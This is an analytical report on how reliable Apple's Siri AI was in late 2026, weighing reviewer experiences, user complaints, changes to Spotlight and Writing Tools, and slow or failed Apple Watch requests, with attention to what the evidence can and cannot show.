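The reviewers' experiences depend a good deal on the type of task. Most of them praise Siri AI for answering questions or finding personal information, while podfeet and Persaud have most of their trouble with commands they give when away from a desk. Some failures are due to missing features. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) explains that Siri AI launched with support for only some kinds of app, a limit that Apple began to lift in the iOS 27.3 beta. But missing features can't explain why Siri sends a Telegram message one day and refuses to the next.

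The most critical accounts are the latest, although steady improvement in the software should have made later reviewers happier. An update could have broken something, which fits the podcaster's remark that Siri had started refusing Telegram messages "lately". Apple's servers may also have been busier after the public release than when testers had to wait for admission, though none of the reviewers measured this. Cases where one person saw a change between versions are better evidence of what updates did. For example, the stray windows that disappeared with macOS 27.2 show that updates can fix particular faults, but this is weak evidence of the general trend.

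The Watch is a more likely cause of the problems, because it relies on a connection to a nearby iPhone that can fail. The garage command and several of Persaud's complaints involve the Watch, while the successes that podfeet and Persaud describe mostly involve an iPhone or a Mac. Which iPhone a reviewer used may also matter. Gizmodo's iPhone Air runs the larger on-device model, which might make its results better than average, but no reviewer compared two phones side by side.

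The old Siri opened the same garage door from the same place, one house away from home, in a few seconds. Poor reception alone therefore can't explain the change, unless the new Siri depends more on the network or handles dropped connections worse. Reception could still contribute to the trouble on walks, because a phone that close to home may be switching between the mobile network and weak home Wi-Fi. Moren's podcast request worked on a highway, so voice commands can work away from home.

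Expectations explain the disagreement between Viticci and Mayo better than they explain the complaints of podfeet and Persaud. Viticci and Mayo describe nearly the same product. Both say that it handles simple questions well and works with the apps it supports, but that AI agents can do things it can't. Mayo writes that nothing it does is cutting-edge and asks who cares. Those limits matter to Viticci because he uses those agents for work. The complaints of podfeet and Persaud include failures that someone with low expectations would still notice, such as a garage door that doesn't open.

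Most likely, Siri AI was good at finding information on a phone or Mac and much less dependable for quick spoken commands, especially through the Watch. A firmer conclusion isn't possible because the device, the connection and often the phone's lock state all changed at once during the walks. Giving the garage command from the Watch indoors, and then from the iPhone on the walking route, would help separate the effects of the device and the connection.

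### What weeks of use can and can't show

The main advantage of these accounts is that the reviewers used the same commands repeatedly. If a command fails one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of marking it as a success. Someone who uses it once a day for 30 days has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, if the failures are independent. Podfeet's reminders would probably have passed a request test.

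Weeks of use also test Siri AI in real surroundings. A list of tests written at a desk would probably leave out opening a garage door at the end of a walk, or a spare phone in the next room answering instead of the Watch.

Over long use, failures also change what people ask Siri to do. If Siri sets reminders only most of the time, users have to check every time, which removes much of the point of asking by voice. Failed timers and reminders make it harder to persuade people who have given up on Siri to try anything beyond timers, weather and music, which Moren thinks may be Apple's biggest challenge.

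This effect can also distort the evidence. After a few months, a reviewer may report fewer failures because they have stopped making the requests that kept failing. Mayo praises Siri AI as competent at actions, but only as long as the user knows which ones it can perform.

None of the reviewers gives a count of successes and failures. Podfeet writes "most of the time", which could mean 60% or 95%. If failures are independent, someone who sets five reminders on a walk would get all five about 8% of the time at the lower rate and 77% at the higher one. The log can't be used to estimate the rate, because it records notable successes and failures but leaves out the ordinary requests in between. The articles by Persaud and Christoffel are also selective, since Persaud set out to list problems and Christoffel to check off wishes.

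The reviewers also had no controls. They compared the new Siri with their memory of the old one, although after the launch they could have spent a week giving Siri Classic the same commands.

These reviewers are far from typical users. All of them write about technology, and several used test versions of Siri AI over the summer. They know how to hold down the crown, rephrase a question or report a bug to Apple. An owner who updated in September and heard nothing after asking for a timer may not have known to try any of these, and may have had no reason to publish a review.

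## Complaints collected from users

Six days after the launch, Mayo (2026) sorted owners' social media complaints into five main categories, starting with network connectivity, in *Five ways that the new Siri AI is frustrating*, written for the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Mayo had praised the assistant over the summer in *The New Siri AI*, and before listing the complaints he says that it gives much better answers than the old Siri did.

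User complaints cover far more phones than any reviewer owns, which makes them useful for finding out what can go wrong. But they leave out nearly everyone whose requests worked, so they are a poor guide to how often problems occur.

### Faults and unmet expectations

Mayo separates people who ran into bugs from people who expected things Apple had never promised. Failing to find a user's alarm is a bug, but Viticci wanted Siri AI to carry out long jobs unsupervised, which would be a new feature.

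Nick, a reader commenting under MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026), described two clear faults. When he asked for the address that a friend had texted him in May, Siri offered to send the friend a message made up of most of the question. He then asked for his "finances" note, and Siri said he had no notes about finances, although his first pinned note was called "Finances 2026". Apple had advertised personal context with very similar requests, so Nick was not expecting too much.

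Nacer (2026), in *Pourquoi le nouveau Siri AI agace tant d’utilisateurs Apple*, covers much the same complaints in French, under different headings. The article came out on the same day as Mayo's, and its summary translates Mayo's opening almost word for word. The two are therefore best treated as one collection, and a few of the details in Nacer's article may have changed in the retelling.

Some of the complaints Nacer describes are about features that the old Siri had and the new one lacks, rather than malfunctions. Apple says that Siri AI does not yet support requests about data in the Health app, and users can no longer begin a command with "Use ChatGPT". ChatGPT is still available as an extension in the Mac's settings, according to Andrew Cunningham's Ars Technica review, which Tsai quotes.

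Other users dislike the design. They find the "Ask Siri" buttons too prominent and complain that a downward swipe that used to show notifications now opens Siri and Spotlight. They also miss a clear transcript in the Dynamic Island, the black area at the top of the iPhone's screen that shows what the phone is doing. The transcript matters most for reliability, because without it users can't tell whether Siri misheard a word or the search failed.

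### Things that Siri could not find

In several of Nacer's examples, Siri couldn't find items that were on the phone. Users asked it to add eggs to their shopping list in Reminders, and it said it couldn't find the list. Others asked it to turn off all their alarms and were told they had none. Siri also lost track of devices connected through HomeKit, and on the Apple Watch it sometimes refused to set a timer because the Clock app was supposedly not installed.

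Nacer suggests that faulty indexing may be to blame. Siri AI looks for personal information in the Spotlight index, so it would not find a note that is missing from the index. Adorno (2026) complains in *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* that the iPhone is always indexing, which drains its battery. This gives Nacer's idea some support, because an index that is never finished might well have gaps.

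The explanation doesn't fit Nick's note. Siri opened it when he gave the full title, "Finances 2026", so it could reach the note but had failed to connect it with the word "finances". That is strange, because Apple designed the index to match on meaning. It is also unclear whether Siri looks up alarms in the same index as notes. If a missing note turns up in a Spotlight search, a gap in the index is an unlikely cause.

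According to Nacer, some phrases that the old Siri handled easily are ambiguous to the new one. This is hardest on long-time users, who had learned exactly what to say.

Adorno asked Siri to recall a fairly recent conversation with a friend about books from his messages, and it returned completely random titles. He also found that Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for identifying what the camera or screen shows, tends to get addresses completely wrong. He would rather Siri told him when it had no answer.

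### Connection errors

Users usually see only the message "Sorry, something went wrong". Mayo reports that some people got it repeatedly when they invoked Siri. If the message appears before they have asked anything, the wording of the request can't be the cause. Mayo says the network "appears" to be responsible.

Nacer also points to poor communication between the iPhone and Apple's servers, and says that some users solved the problem by changing their Wi-Fi settings or turning off a VPN, a service that sends the phone's traffic through another company's server. A VPN could plausibly interfere with Siri's connection, but an intermittent error will often disappear after any attempted fix. If one request in four fails at random, someone who gets an error, turns off the VPN and tries again will succeed 75% of the time even if the VPN is harmless. Turning the VPN on and off several times and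 checking whether errors are more frequent when it is on would provide much better evidence.

Cunningham switched off the internet on a Mac and found that most Siri queries fail without it. This confirms that a dropped connection can make a request fail, but not that it caused any particular error. An overloaded Apple server, or a program that crashes on the phone after the server replies, could produce the same message.

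The message "Sorry, something went wrong, please try again" is also older than Siri AI. In *no more siri after ios 26*, a thread on the MacRumors forum, the owner of a new iPhone 16 describes getting it after updating to iOS 26. Siri failed at home on Wi-Fi, in the car and outdoors on the mobile network, even when asked for the time, while everything else that used the internet worked. Restarting the phone several times and switching Wi-Fi, mobile data, airplane mode and Siri off and on didn't help. So the message alone doesn't show that an error came from the new models or Private Cloud Compute.

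#### Friday the 13th

In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum from the beta period, a tester reported that Siri AI answered "When is the next Friday the 13th?" with "Uh oh, something went wrong." The tester reproduced the error several times and saw it with other simple questions. Restarting the phone and checking the network connection did not help. A second user reported having the same problem since the first beta and said they had tried everything.

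The first tester assumed that such an easy question should run on the phone. That may be wrong, because a question that is easy for a person can still go to a server. Checking the network shows that the phone can reach the internet, but the fault could still be in the connection to Apple's servers or in the servers themselves.

An Apple engineer who signs as Albert asked whether the problem was still there in beta 4, released on 20 July, and requested a bug report. The user Gabi111 filed one and later asked about a fix. Albert replied that Apple could not share updates on specific reports in the forum and pointed to Feedback Assistant, Apple's tool for tracking them. The thread ends with no explanation of the cause and no fix.

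This thread is better evidence than most complaints. The tester gives the exact question and error, so anyone with the same beta could have tried it. Two people reported the same symptom, so a single damaged phone is unlikely to be the cause. But the thread is about a summer beta, and Apple may have fixed this fault before the launch, even if other faults with the same error message remained.

#### Lost conversations

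*Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27*, a Russian-language article published by a Ukrainian news site on 1 October, reports that Siri AI regularly loses its connection to Apple's servers, which produces the "Something went wrong" message and resets the context of the conversation. After a reset, a user who had asked about a concert and then about tickets would have to name the concert again.

The article doesn't say who observed this or how. It also claims that Siri AI keeps no history of its interactions, but Cunningham describes a Siri app that lists every question and conversation in order. Perhaps the article means that Siri couldn't use old conversations in new answers, which would have been a fair complaint at the time. Its account of lost context is plausible but needs a better source. Earlier questions might remain in the Siri app even when Siri can no longer follow on from them.

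Adorno describes failures with no error message. Siri was unavailable a number of times, or kept "thinking" and never replied. He speculates that a server outage could be the cause, and asks for an error message so that users at least know to try something else. Counts of connection errors based on the error message would miss these failures.

### The Reddit complaints

On 9 November, the technology site BGR published Stinson's report on complaints from Reddit. The most detailed came from someone using Siri AI while buying groceries. Siri marked off items on the shopping list as asked, then read out what was left. At home, the shopper discovered that Siri had left out some items. The shopper repeated the request "over and over" and got the same incomplete answer each time.

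Siri's answer was wrong in the same way every time, which suggests a fixed fault in how it reads or shortens the list. A bad connection would more likely produce an error, or different results on different attempts. Siri had found the list and changed it, so this fault differs from the one where it can't find a list at all. A person in a shop is unlikely to notice the error, because they asked Siri so that they wouldn't have to read the list.

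Other Reddit users said that Siri AI had failed to turn on lights, read messages without an unlocked iPhone, or register commands from people with certain accents. Some preferred the old Siri and said they would use other chatbots for more specific or personal tasks.

The complaint about lights resembles the one about missing HomeKit devices in Nacer's article, but the lights could have "failed to turn on" for several reasons. Siri might not have found the lamp, might have misheard its name, or might have sent the command while the lamp was offline. Turning on the same lamp from Apple's Home app would rule out the last cause.

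The complaint about messages is partly about privacy. Nacer writes that Siri AI sometimes requires users to unlock the phone even when they have allowed Siri on the lock screen, which is a nuisance in the car or with AirPods. But if Siri read private messages aloud from any locked phone, a stranger who picked it up could hear them. Allowing Siri on the lock screen may not mean allowing it to read everything aloud. The inconsistency, which the Podfeet log also reports, looks more like a bug.

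Stinson does not name the accents. Each national variant of English that Siri AI supports covers many accents, and some of the people affected may speak English as a second language. Newer devices have more accurate dictation, so the same speaker might do better on a different phone. An easy check is to type the failed request; if that works, speech recognition probably caused the failure.

### Complaints after iOS 27.2

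Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October, but some of the people quoted in the November articles may not have installed it. Stinson mentions the update's new languages and improved memory but doesn't say which version the Reddit users had. Adorno describes what he had found in iOS 27 "so far", which could include failures from September.

| Complaint | September and early October | November |
|---|---|---|
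| Error message or no reply | Mayo, Nacer | Persaud, Adorno |
| Personal information missing or wrong | Nacer, Nick's comment | Stinson, Adorno |
| Lights and other home devices | Nacer | Stinson |
| Demands to unlock the phone | Nacer | Stinson |
| Accents | | Stinson |
| No memory of earlier conversations | *Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27* | |

The best evidence that a problem outlasted the update concerns missing replies. Persaud wrote on 8 November that Siri often stays silent after her questions, and Adorno was still complaining about unanswered requests on 27 November. Both were using the assistant themselves. Wrong answers about personal information probably persisted too, since Adorno says that Siri "struggles" with Messages, Notes and Calendar. The November evidence for problems with lights, locked phones and accents comes only from Reddit comments, whose writers may have been using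 an older version.

The complaint in the last row is the only one that Apple clearly addressed. iOS 27.2 gave Siri AI recall of past conversations less than four weeks after the Russian-language article criticized its lack of long-term memory. Apple must have started developing this feature well before the article appeared, so the complaint can't have prompted it.

An empty cell in the table means only that none of these articles mentions the problem. For example, accents might have caused trouble from the first day even though none of the September lists mentions them.

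### What Apple acknowledged and changed

Apple had admitted to some faults before the launch. PhoneArena's *Apple reveals Siri AI known issues and workarounds* lists seven from the release notes for the eighth iOS 27 beta, which came out in September. In the most worrying one, a user who searched for photos, selected a few and said "Send these" might find that Siri had sent every photo from the search. Apple advised users to select the photos in the Photos app before giving the command.

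Siri also couldn't understand "photo one" or "photo four", showed incomplete information from Maps, and gave the wrong number of pictures when adding them to an album. When asked for the last message, it might read out spam from an unknown sender, so Apple suggested naming the sender. Siri could also cut off the ends of words when repeating driving directions. Several of the workarounds involve doing the task by hand, which is reasonable advice for testers but doesn't help much while driving.

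In one entry, Apple warned that Siri might respond slowly in CarPlay, especially if the device was hot or the network connection was poor, and advised trying again once the phone had cooled or the connection had improved. Apple thus confirmed that a weak network affects Siri AI, but the entry covers only slow replies in CarPlay during the beta, not the "Sorry, something went wrong" message on a home network.

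PhoneArena also describes a common problem in which Siri mistakes a pause in speech for the end of a request. This may be why some people believe that Siri ignores half of what they say. Users can fix it without an update by lengthening the wait under Settings > Accessibility > Siri > Siri Pause Time, or by holding down the side button until they finish speaking. PhoneArena's reviewer, who had used Siri AI since the first beta, found that it improved with every version.

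The iOS 27.3 beta does more than iOS 27.2 to address the complaints. It restores access to health data, which users had missed. It also improves control of smart-home devices, which may help with lights, although the update might only add new kinds of commands without making the existing ones more reliable.

The privacy fix in the third beta corrects an error in which Siri AI showed protected items without asking for an unlock. Some users will therefore have to unlock their phones more often, which may displease those who dislike doing so.

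### From complaints to a failure rate

MacDailyNews wrote in the first week that users and Apple sites were reporting slow replies, odd behavior on the Watch, and failures on requests that the old Siri would have handled. The site itself considered Siri AI a huge improvement, "not even in the same universe" as its predecessor. The first three readers to comment were divided. One found it pretty solid and now used it instead of other companies' chatbots for most random questions. Another, Nick, was unimpressed. The third thought it was a bit slow and imperfect at doing things on the iPhone, but much better than before.

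The three commenters chose to write under an article about complaints, on a site for Apple enthusiasts, so their comments don't show that a third of users are unhappy. Three hundred comments would have the same weakness, because they would still leave out the people who had no reason to write.

The number of complaints about a fault depends on how many people use the assistant, what share of them encounter the fault, and what share of those post about it. Suppose that 2 million people use Siri AI. If 1% of them have a certain fault and 1% of those post about it, there will be 200 complaints. If 10% have the fault but only 0.1% of those post about it, there will also be 200 complaints, even though the fault is ten times as common.

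The share of affected users who post probably varies a good deal between faults. An assistant that says a full list of alarms doesn't exist makes a better story than one that takes three seconds too long. Some failures never reach Reddit because the user doesn't notice them, as nearly happened with the groceries. Any collection of complaints is therefore likely to overrepresent strange and obvious faults and underrepresent small delays and omissions.

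Changes in the number of complaints over time are just as hard to interpret. Many owners were still on the waitlist in the first week. As Apple let them in, complaints could have doubled because twice as many people had the assistant. Complaints could also have fallen in November because the people with the most trouble had gone back to Siri Classic.

Retelling can also make a problem sound more common. Mayo wrote that "some users" repeatedly saw the connection error. Retelling Mayo's report, Nacer wrote "de nombreux utilisateurs" (many users) but gave no new evidence. A reader who found both articles might think two journalists had independently noticed a widespread fault.

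Adorno makes the strongest complaint, writing that Siri AI is "most of the time" guessing, getting data wrong and generally unreliable. Pogue, by contrast, had only a handful of failures in 125 requests. Adorno doesn't say how many requests he made, and he was listing annoyances, so "most of the time" is better read as an expression of frustration than as a failure rate above 50%. His examples are still evidence that these particular failures happened.

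Complaints can't show how common these problems are, but a survey could if it sampled at random from everyone with Siri AI turned on. If 200 of 1,000 such people reported a connection error in the past week, the true share would probably be between about 17.5% and 22.5%. An open poll on an Apple forum could be far off, however many people replied.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. People remember an infuriating failure better than routine successes such as setting a timer, so asking "How often does Siri fail?" would invite exaggeration. "Did your last request work?" is easier to answer accurately, and the answers from a large sample give the failure rate per request. Apple's server records wouldn't depend on memory, but they would miss every request that never reached the servers, so the phone itself would have to count connection errors.

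## Changes to Spotlight search and Writing Tools

Some complaints about iOS 27 concern features that people had used for years before Siri AI existed. Apple put the new assistant on the same screen as Spotlight, which mostly added to search that still works as before. But Apple also replaced the Writing Tools panel, which offered proofreading, rewriting and composing across the system, with a prompt to ask Siri. This removed buttons that some people used every day.

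When Apple (2026) announced the new Apple Intelligence features in June, it said that many of them let users "simply describe what they're looking for". This suits unusual tasks, because users don't need to know which app has the answer or which button makes the change. For tasks people do twenty times a day, a button is usually quicker than a description, and it does the same thing every time.

### Search and Siri on one screen

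Swiping down on the Home Screen still opens a search field, which now also takes typed or spoken questions for Siri. Moren says that swiping down from the center of the top edge opens it too, in any app. On the Mac, Command + Space opens the combined search and Siri window. Tom's Guide's *I spent 48 hours with Siri AI on macOS Golden Gate* (2026) found in the beta that people could still search for apps there, and could also ask questions such as where a restaurant is.

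Beebom's *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* lists the new swipe among its writer's most-used features after a week with the first developer beta. The gesture let the writer do calculations on top of another app. Some users in Nacer's article disliked it because the same swipe used to show their notifications. The phone works as Apple intended in both cases, so the disagreement is about design and a bug fix won't resolve it.

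Spotlight looks up files and contacts in an index on the device, while Siri AI usually needs Apple's servers. Wirth put a phone in airplane mode and tried dozens of Siri commands, and none worked. That result is hard to reconcile with All Things How's account that commands for timers and lights are handled on the device. Someone without a connection should still be able to find a contact by typing the name, but probably can't ask Siri for the number.

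### Counting the steps

Apple's *Use Spotlight Search on your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch* lists four steps for searching from the Home Screen: swipe down, tap the search field, type, and tap a result. If the first list doesn't include the right result, tapping Show More or Search in App adds a step. For iOS 27, the page adds only that Siri AI is also available after the swipe. The title still mentions the iPod touch, so Apple may not have rewritten the steps for the new screen.

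In iOS 27, a new swipe lets someone reading their mail look for a friend's contact card, a file with the friend's name in its title, or a web page about the friend without first leaving the mail app. This takes four steps instead of five.

| Wanted item | Before iOS 27 | iOS 27, several results shown | iOS 27, only the contact shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| File | 5 | 4 | 5 |
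| Web page | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The last column assumes that Spotlight now shows a single result and hides the rest behind further taps, an unsourced claim from early October. If the claim were true, a search that starts inside an app would still take no more steps than before. People who start from the Home Screen, where the new swipe saves no steps, would need five steps instead of four to reach the file or the web page.

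The claim is probably wrong as a general description. AppleMagazine's *iPhone Spotlight in iOS 27 Deserves More Attention* describes an Apple image of a search for "Olivia Rico", which shows a contact, suggestions, a calendar event for her 19th birthday and related photos together. Apple chose the image, so it may be tidier than an ordinary search, but it shows the design can display several kinds of result at once. In Digital Trends' *3 Siri AI features that have genuinely improved my day-to-day life*, a reviewer who already liked Spotlight found that search had improved "across the board".

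The claim may describe searches that have one very strong match or that Spotlight treats as a question for Siri. There is no good evidence that a single result was ever the normal view, in the betas or in the released version. A screenshot showing the search words and the iOS version would establish at least one case.

### Results that never appear

Spotlight failing to find a file is a more serious problem than needing an extra tap to reach it. In *Indexing won't finish*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an iPhone 17 Pro Max owner running an iOS 27 beta reported incomplete and inconsistent Spotlight results. The owner had restarted the phone several times and left it on Wi-Fi and power long enough that indexing should have finished, but the problem remained.

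This search behavior is clearly a fault. In its June overview of the new systems, Apple (2026) says it rebuilt search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail to make it more stable and efficient, and gave Mail a new way of ranking its top results. One phone running test software can't show how common the fault was. But Adorno was still complaining in late November that the iPhone was always indexing, so some indexing problems may have continued after the beta.

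Users can check for this fault by searching inside the app that holds the missing item. If a file appears in the Files app but not in Spotlight, the index is probably incomplete. If Spotlight lists the file further down, the cause is the ranking or the layout.

### Bringing back the old Spotlight

According to Cunningham's review of macOS 27, which Tsai quotes, Mac users who leave the Siri AI beta, either by turning Siri off or by choosing Siri Classic, get the old Spotlight screen back. The iPhone may well do the same, but Cunningham was reviewing the Mac.

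After the update, iPhone owners see a prompt to enable Siri AI, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. Those who declined may therefore never have seen the combined screen.

Everyone else has to give up Siri AI altogether to get the old screen back, including the searches through mail and messages that reviewers liked most. Switching back may not fix missing results either, because Apple rebuilt the search itself as well as the screen, and Cunningham describes only the old interface returning.

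### From Proofread to Write with Siri

Writing Tools had a Proofread button from iOS 18.1 onwards. MacRumors' *iOS 18.1* explains that users selected text, tapped Writing Tools and then tapped Proofread. This worked in both Apple's and other companies' apps. The tool missed some advanced punctuation errors, such as those involving semicolons and ellipses, but MacRumors thought its biggest drawback was perhaps that it applied all its corrections together. A writer who disagreed with one correction had to deal with it separately.

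The Writing Tools panel disappeared in June. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reports that the keyboard now prompts users to write with Siri, and that buttons such as "Friendly" and "Professional" are gone. Users instead ask Siri in their own words to proofread, rewrite or draft text.

Apple also added automatic proofreading, which suggests spelling and grammar corrections as people type. This helps people who never opened the old panel, since they no longer have to ask for corrections. It is less useful for checking a finished letter, which people may still have to ask Siri to do.

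Three weeks before Apple's announcement, MacRumors' *Apple Expanding AI Writing Tools With Grammar Checker in iOS 27* (2026) reported plans for a menu that would show each suggested revision next to the original. Users would be able to move between flagged passages and accept or reject revisions one by one or all at once. That would have fixed the main drawback of Proofread. Apple's announcement covers automatic proofreading but does not mention such a menu, so its absence would disappoint readers who expected it, but Apple had not promised it.

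Another unsourced claim from October is that iOS 27 removed the count of changes and the buttons for stepping through them. This is unconfirmed but plausible, because Apple removed the whole panel. If it is true, users lost a way to review corrections, though according to MacRumors the original Proofread never let them approve each one.

A count of changes is useful even if users can't approve each one. Someone who expects three typing errors in a letter and sees that the tool made twelve changes knows to reread it closely. Without the count, they have to compare the two versions themselves or trust the result.

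### Complaints about the missing button

In *New Apple Intelligence*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user describes writing for work in several languages, most of them not their own. The user praises the improved Siri but misses a Proofread shortcut that replaced the whole text automatically. Now the user copies the text into Siri, copies the answer and pastes it back, and these extra steps add up quickly over a day of writing.

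The copying may not always be necessary, since 9to5Mac describes a prompt on the keyboard, but the prompt may not have appeared in the app this person was using. A second forum thread, *Writing tools*, makes that more likely. Its author found the new tools "sometimes available, sometimes not", sometimes on the keyboard and sometimes in a menu, and asked Apple to restore the old arrangement.

That message complains about both a design decision, moving proofreading into Siri, and a malfunction, a tool that comes and goes in the same place. Apple could fix the malfunction without changing the design. Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team asked for a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem, then treated the thread about the lost shortcut as a duplicate. A bug report may help with the disappearing tool, but it is unlikely to bring back a shortcut that Apple removed on purpose.

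Neither user says which version of the software they had, so it is unclear whether the trouble affected the released version. Both remember the old tools fondly, one of them as "flawless", but others had found them inconsistent. Pixel Envy's *On the Undesign of Apple Intelligence Features* describes a blue Writing Tools button on the Mac that appeared beside selected text in TextEdit and MarsEdit but not in Pages or BBEdit. The tools were also in a menu, but Apple had not made them easy to find even in its own apps.

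Automatic proofreading drew different objections. The most popular comment under MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* pleaded for a way to turn everything off. Another reader thought automatic proofreading could be useful but wanted separate switches for individual features, and a third called the proofreading tool invaluable. They were reacting to an announcement, so their comments are evidence of what they wanted, not of how well the feature works. The Screen Time settings do have a separate control for writing help.

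It is less clear what replaces the old panel for people without Siri AI. Apple Intelligence supports many more languages than Siri AI did at launch, and iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI at all. Cunningham mentions that the old Spotlight screen returns with Siri Classic, but that doesn't guarantee that the Proofread button does too.

### When a correction becomes a rewrite

Another claim, made in early October, is that Siri may write new text when asked to correct mistakes. No published example supports this, but the new design makes such an error plausible. MacRumors lists possible requests, including "Shorten this to three sentences", "Draft a thank you note for a gift" and "How can I improve this email?" The first changes an existing text, the second needs a new one, and the third could be a request for advice. Siri has to infer from the wording which of these the user wants, whereas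 the Proofread button specified the task.

When Nick, the MacDailyNews reader, asked for a friend's address, Siri made a similar mistake and offered to write to the friend. A request to correct a letter could go wrong in the same way.

Whether a rewrite is a fault depends on what the user asked for. "Make this better" is vague, so a new version is a reasonable response even if the user dislikes it. If the user asked Siri to "Correct only the spelling" and it returned a new paragraph, it failed. This failure matters most in a contract or a quotation, where rewording may change the meaning.

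A tester could easily test this by putting five spelling mistakes into a paragraph, asking Siri ten times to correct only the spelling, and comparing each result with the original. A good result fixes the five mistakes and leaves every other word alone. The tester could then repeat the trial with the old Proofread button on a device still running iOS 26 to find out whether unwanted changes are new or just more noticeable.

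### Slang in images and ChatGPT's view of the screen

Another reported limit, which is even less certain, is that Siri AI sends informal text in images to Apple Translate when its own language model might do better. For example, the German phrase "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" literally means "I only understand train station", but German speakers use it to say that they don't understand something. A translation service may give the literal version, while a language model can explain the idiom if asked.

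No published test has established which system Siri uses to translate text in images, and a bad translation alone would not show which one produced it. Siri might also have misread the letters. A user could type the same phrase and ask Siri to explain it. If the typed request works and the image fails, the problem may be in reading the image or in the choice of translator. Sending all translations to one service would be a design choice, although it would handle slang poorly.

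The other report is that ChatGPT and other outside models have lost some of their access to what is on the screen. ChatGPT is still available as an extension on the Mac, but that doesn't confirm or refute the report, because an extension can answer questions without seeing the screen.

If Apple did restrict this access, it probably did so on purpose. Siri AI can now read the screen itself, which gives Apple less reason to pass private information to another company. People who preferred ChatGPT's answers would have to take a screenshot and upload it to the ChatGPT app.

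## Slow and failed requests on Apple Watch

After the update to watchOS 27, some Apple Watch owners could no longer rely on Siri to set a timer, one of the Watch's simplest tasks. The old Siri could handle such a request on the Watch itself. Siri AI also needs the owner's iPhone, so a request can fail because of a problem with the phone or its connection to the Watch.

### From the Watch to the iPhone and back

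The wearer starts a Siri AI request by holding down the Digital Crown (the dial on the side of the Watch), saying the wake phrase, or raising the wrist and speaking. According to iThinkDifferent's *Which Apple Watch models support Siri AI in watchOS 27*, the Watch then sends the request to the paired iPhone, which either handles it with its own model or passes it to Apple's servers. MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) also reports that processing relies on a nearby iPhone. A request that needs a server therefore depends on two connections, one from the Watch to the iPhone and one from the iPhone to Apple.

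Apple's release notes, reproduced in iClarified's *watchOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), confirm that the new, more expressive voices on the Watch use models on the paired phone, which must be an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or newer.

It is less clear what the Watch still does by itself. According to iPhone in Canada's *Here’s Why Your Apple Watch Won’t Get New Siri AI* (2026), the phone handles the heaviest computing, which would leave some lighter work for the Watch. A developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Are supported Apple Watch models able to access SiriAI*, whether Siri AI could do anything on the Watch without internet access, and whether a Watch with its own mobile connection could use it with no iPhone nearby.

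Other AI features work without the phone. Workout Buddy, which gives spoken encouragement during exercise, now needs only Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. Another developer wrote in *Can any Apple Watch running WatchOS 27 access PCC via Foundation Models?* that, as they understood Apple's documentation, other companies' Watch apps could use Private Cloud Compute without an iPhone. If that is right, the Watch can reach Apple's servers directly, and Siri probably needs the phone for something else, such as its index of personal information.

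Siri AI works on the Apple Watch Series 9 and later, Ultra 2 and later, and SE 3, according to HotHardware's *Will Your Apple Device Run Siri AI?*, which cites Apple's June press release, and eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* (2026). The paired iPhone must also support Siri AI, so someone with a new Watch and a standard iPhone 15 can't use it on either device.

### Timers before Siri AI

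Apple (2023) said that the Series 9 was the first Apple Watch that could process Siri requests itself. Siri no longer needed Wi-Fi or a mobile network for requests that require no information from the internet, such as starting a workout or setting a timer. Apple promised quicker and more reliable results.

iDrop News' *The Fashionably Late watchOS 27 Beta 2 Has Arrived* explains that this worked only on the Series 9, the Ultra 2 and newer models, because it required the Neural Engine, the part of the chip that runs machine-learning models. Those are also the oldest models that can run watchOS 27. Everyone who installed the update therefore had a Watch that could already handle a timer alone.

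The most popular comment under the MacRumors article was a complaint that Apple had dropped many older watches for a feature "still processed on the iPhone". The complaint is reasonable if the iPhone does all the processing, but the Watch may still do some of it, or another part of watchOS 27 may need the newer chip.

The old Siri also had trouble with timers. In *Apple Watch Siri annoyance setting timer* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, the owner of an SE 3 running watchOS 26 describes asking for a 20-minute timer. The words appeared correctly on the screen, but Siri nearly always asked "For how long?" The timer started after the owner repeated the length.

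### The summer betas

Siri AI was missing from the first watchOS beta in June, though Apple promised it for a later beta in a press release footnote. The second watchOS beta, released a day after those for Apple's other devices, also lacked it. Siri AI arrived in beta 3 on 6 July, which left ten weeks of testing before the public release, compared with fourteen on the iPhone.

Some testers were impressed immediately. One MacRumors reader asked the Watch for a healthier ice cream recipe while their phone was several rooms away. Siri suggested a recipe, added the ingredients to a grocery list in Reminders and saved the recipe in Notes.

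MacStories' *watchOS 27*, a preview written about a week after beta 3, reports that Siri requests on the Watch frequently failed or timed out. Siri sometimes cut the reviewer off before he had finished a question, and he had been unable to set a timer on the Watch since the update. He didn't see these bugs on the iPhone. Some requests did work on the Watch. Siri found his seat numbers for a comedy show, and when he needed a friend's web address in the middle of a conversation, it found the address in a message he remembered sending to his wife.

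The Verge's hands-on test, which eWeek summarizes, had similar results. Siri handled reminders, searches of personal information and follow-up questions, but it sometimes responded slowly, needed more careful wording or redirected the request to the phone.

In *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch*, 9to5Mac senior editor Zac Hall (2026) calls Siri "remarkably unusable" on the Watch in July and August. It was slow to start workouts, send texts and control smart home devices, and sometimes it couldn't set alarms or create reminders. Hall advised anyone setting a timer while cooking to subtract at least 30 seconds to allow for the delay. After two months without signs of improvement, he half expected Apple to remove Siri AI from the next beta.

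Hall wrote on 3 September, after using beta 8 for a few days, that the difference was "night-and-day" and that all his problems appeared to be gone. He added that other people might still have them. In the top comment under the 9to5Mac article, a reader called JanK reported that an Apple Watch Ultra 2 was still slow to respond on the latest beta.

### Pearson's Watch after the release

Apple released watchOS 27 eleven days after Hall's article. On 24 September, Dave Pearson, the programmer who blogs as davep, called the new Siri "a huge step backwards". He sets timers and reminders by voice on his Watch every day, and Siri had responded almost instantly under the old software.

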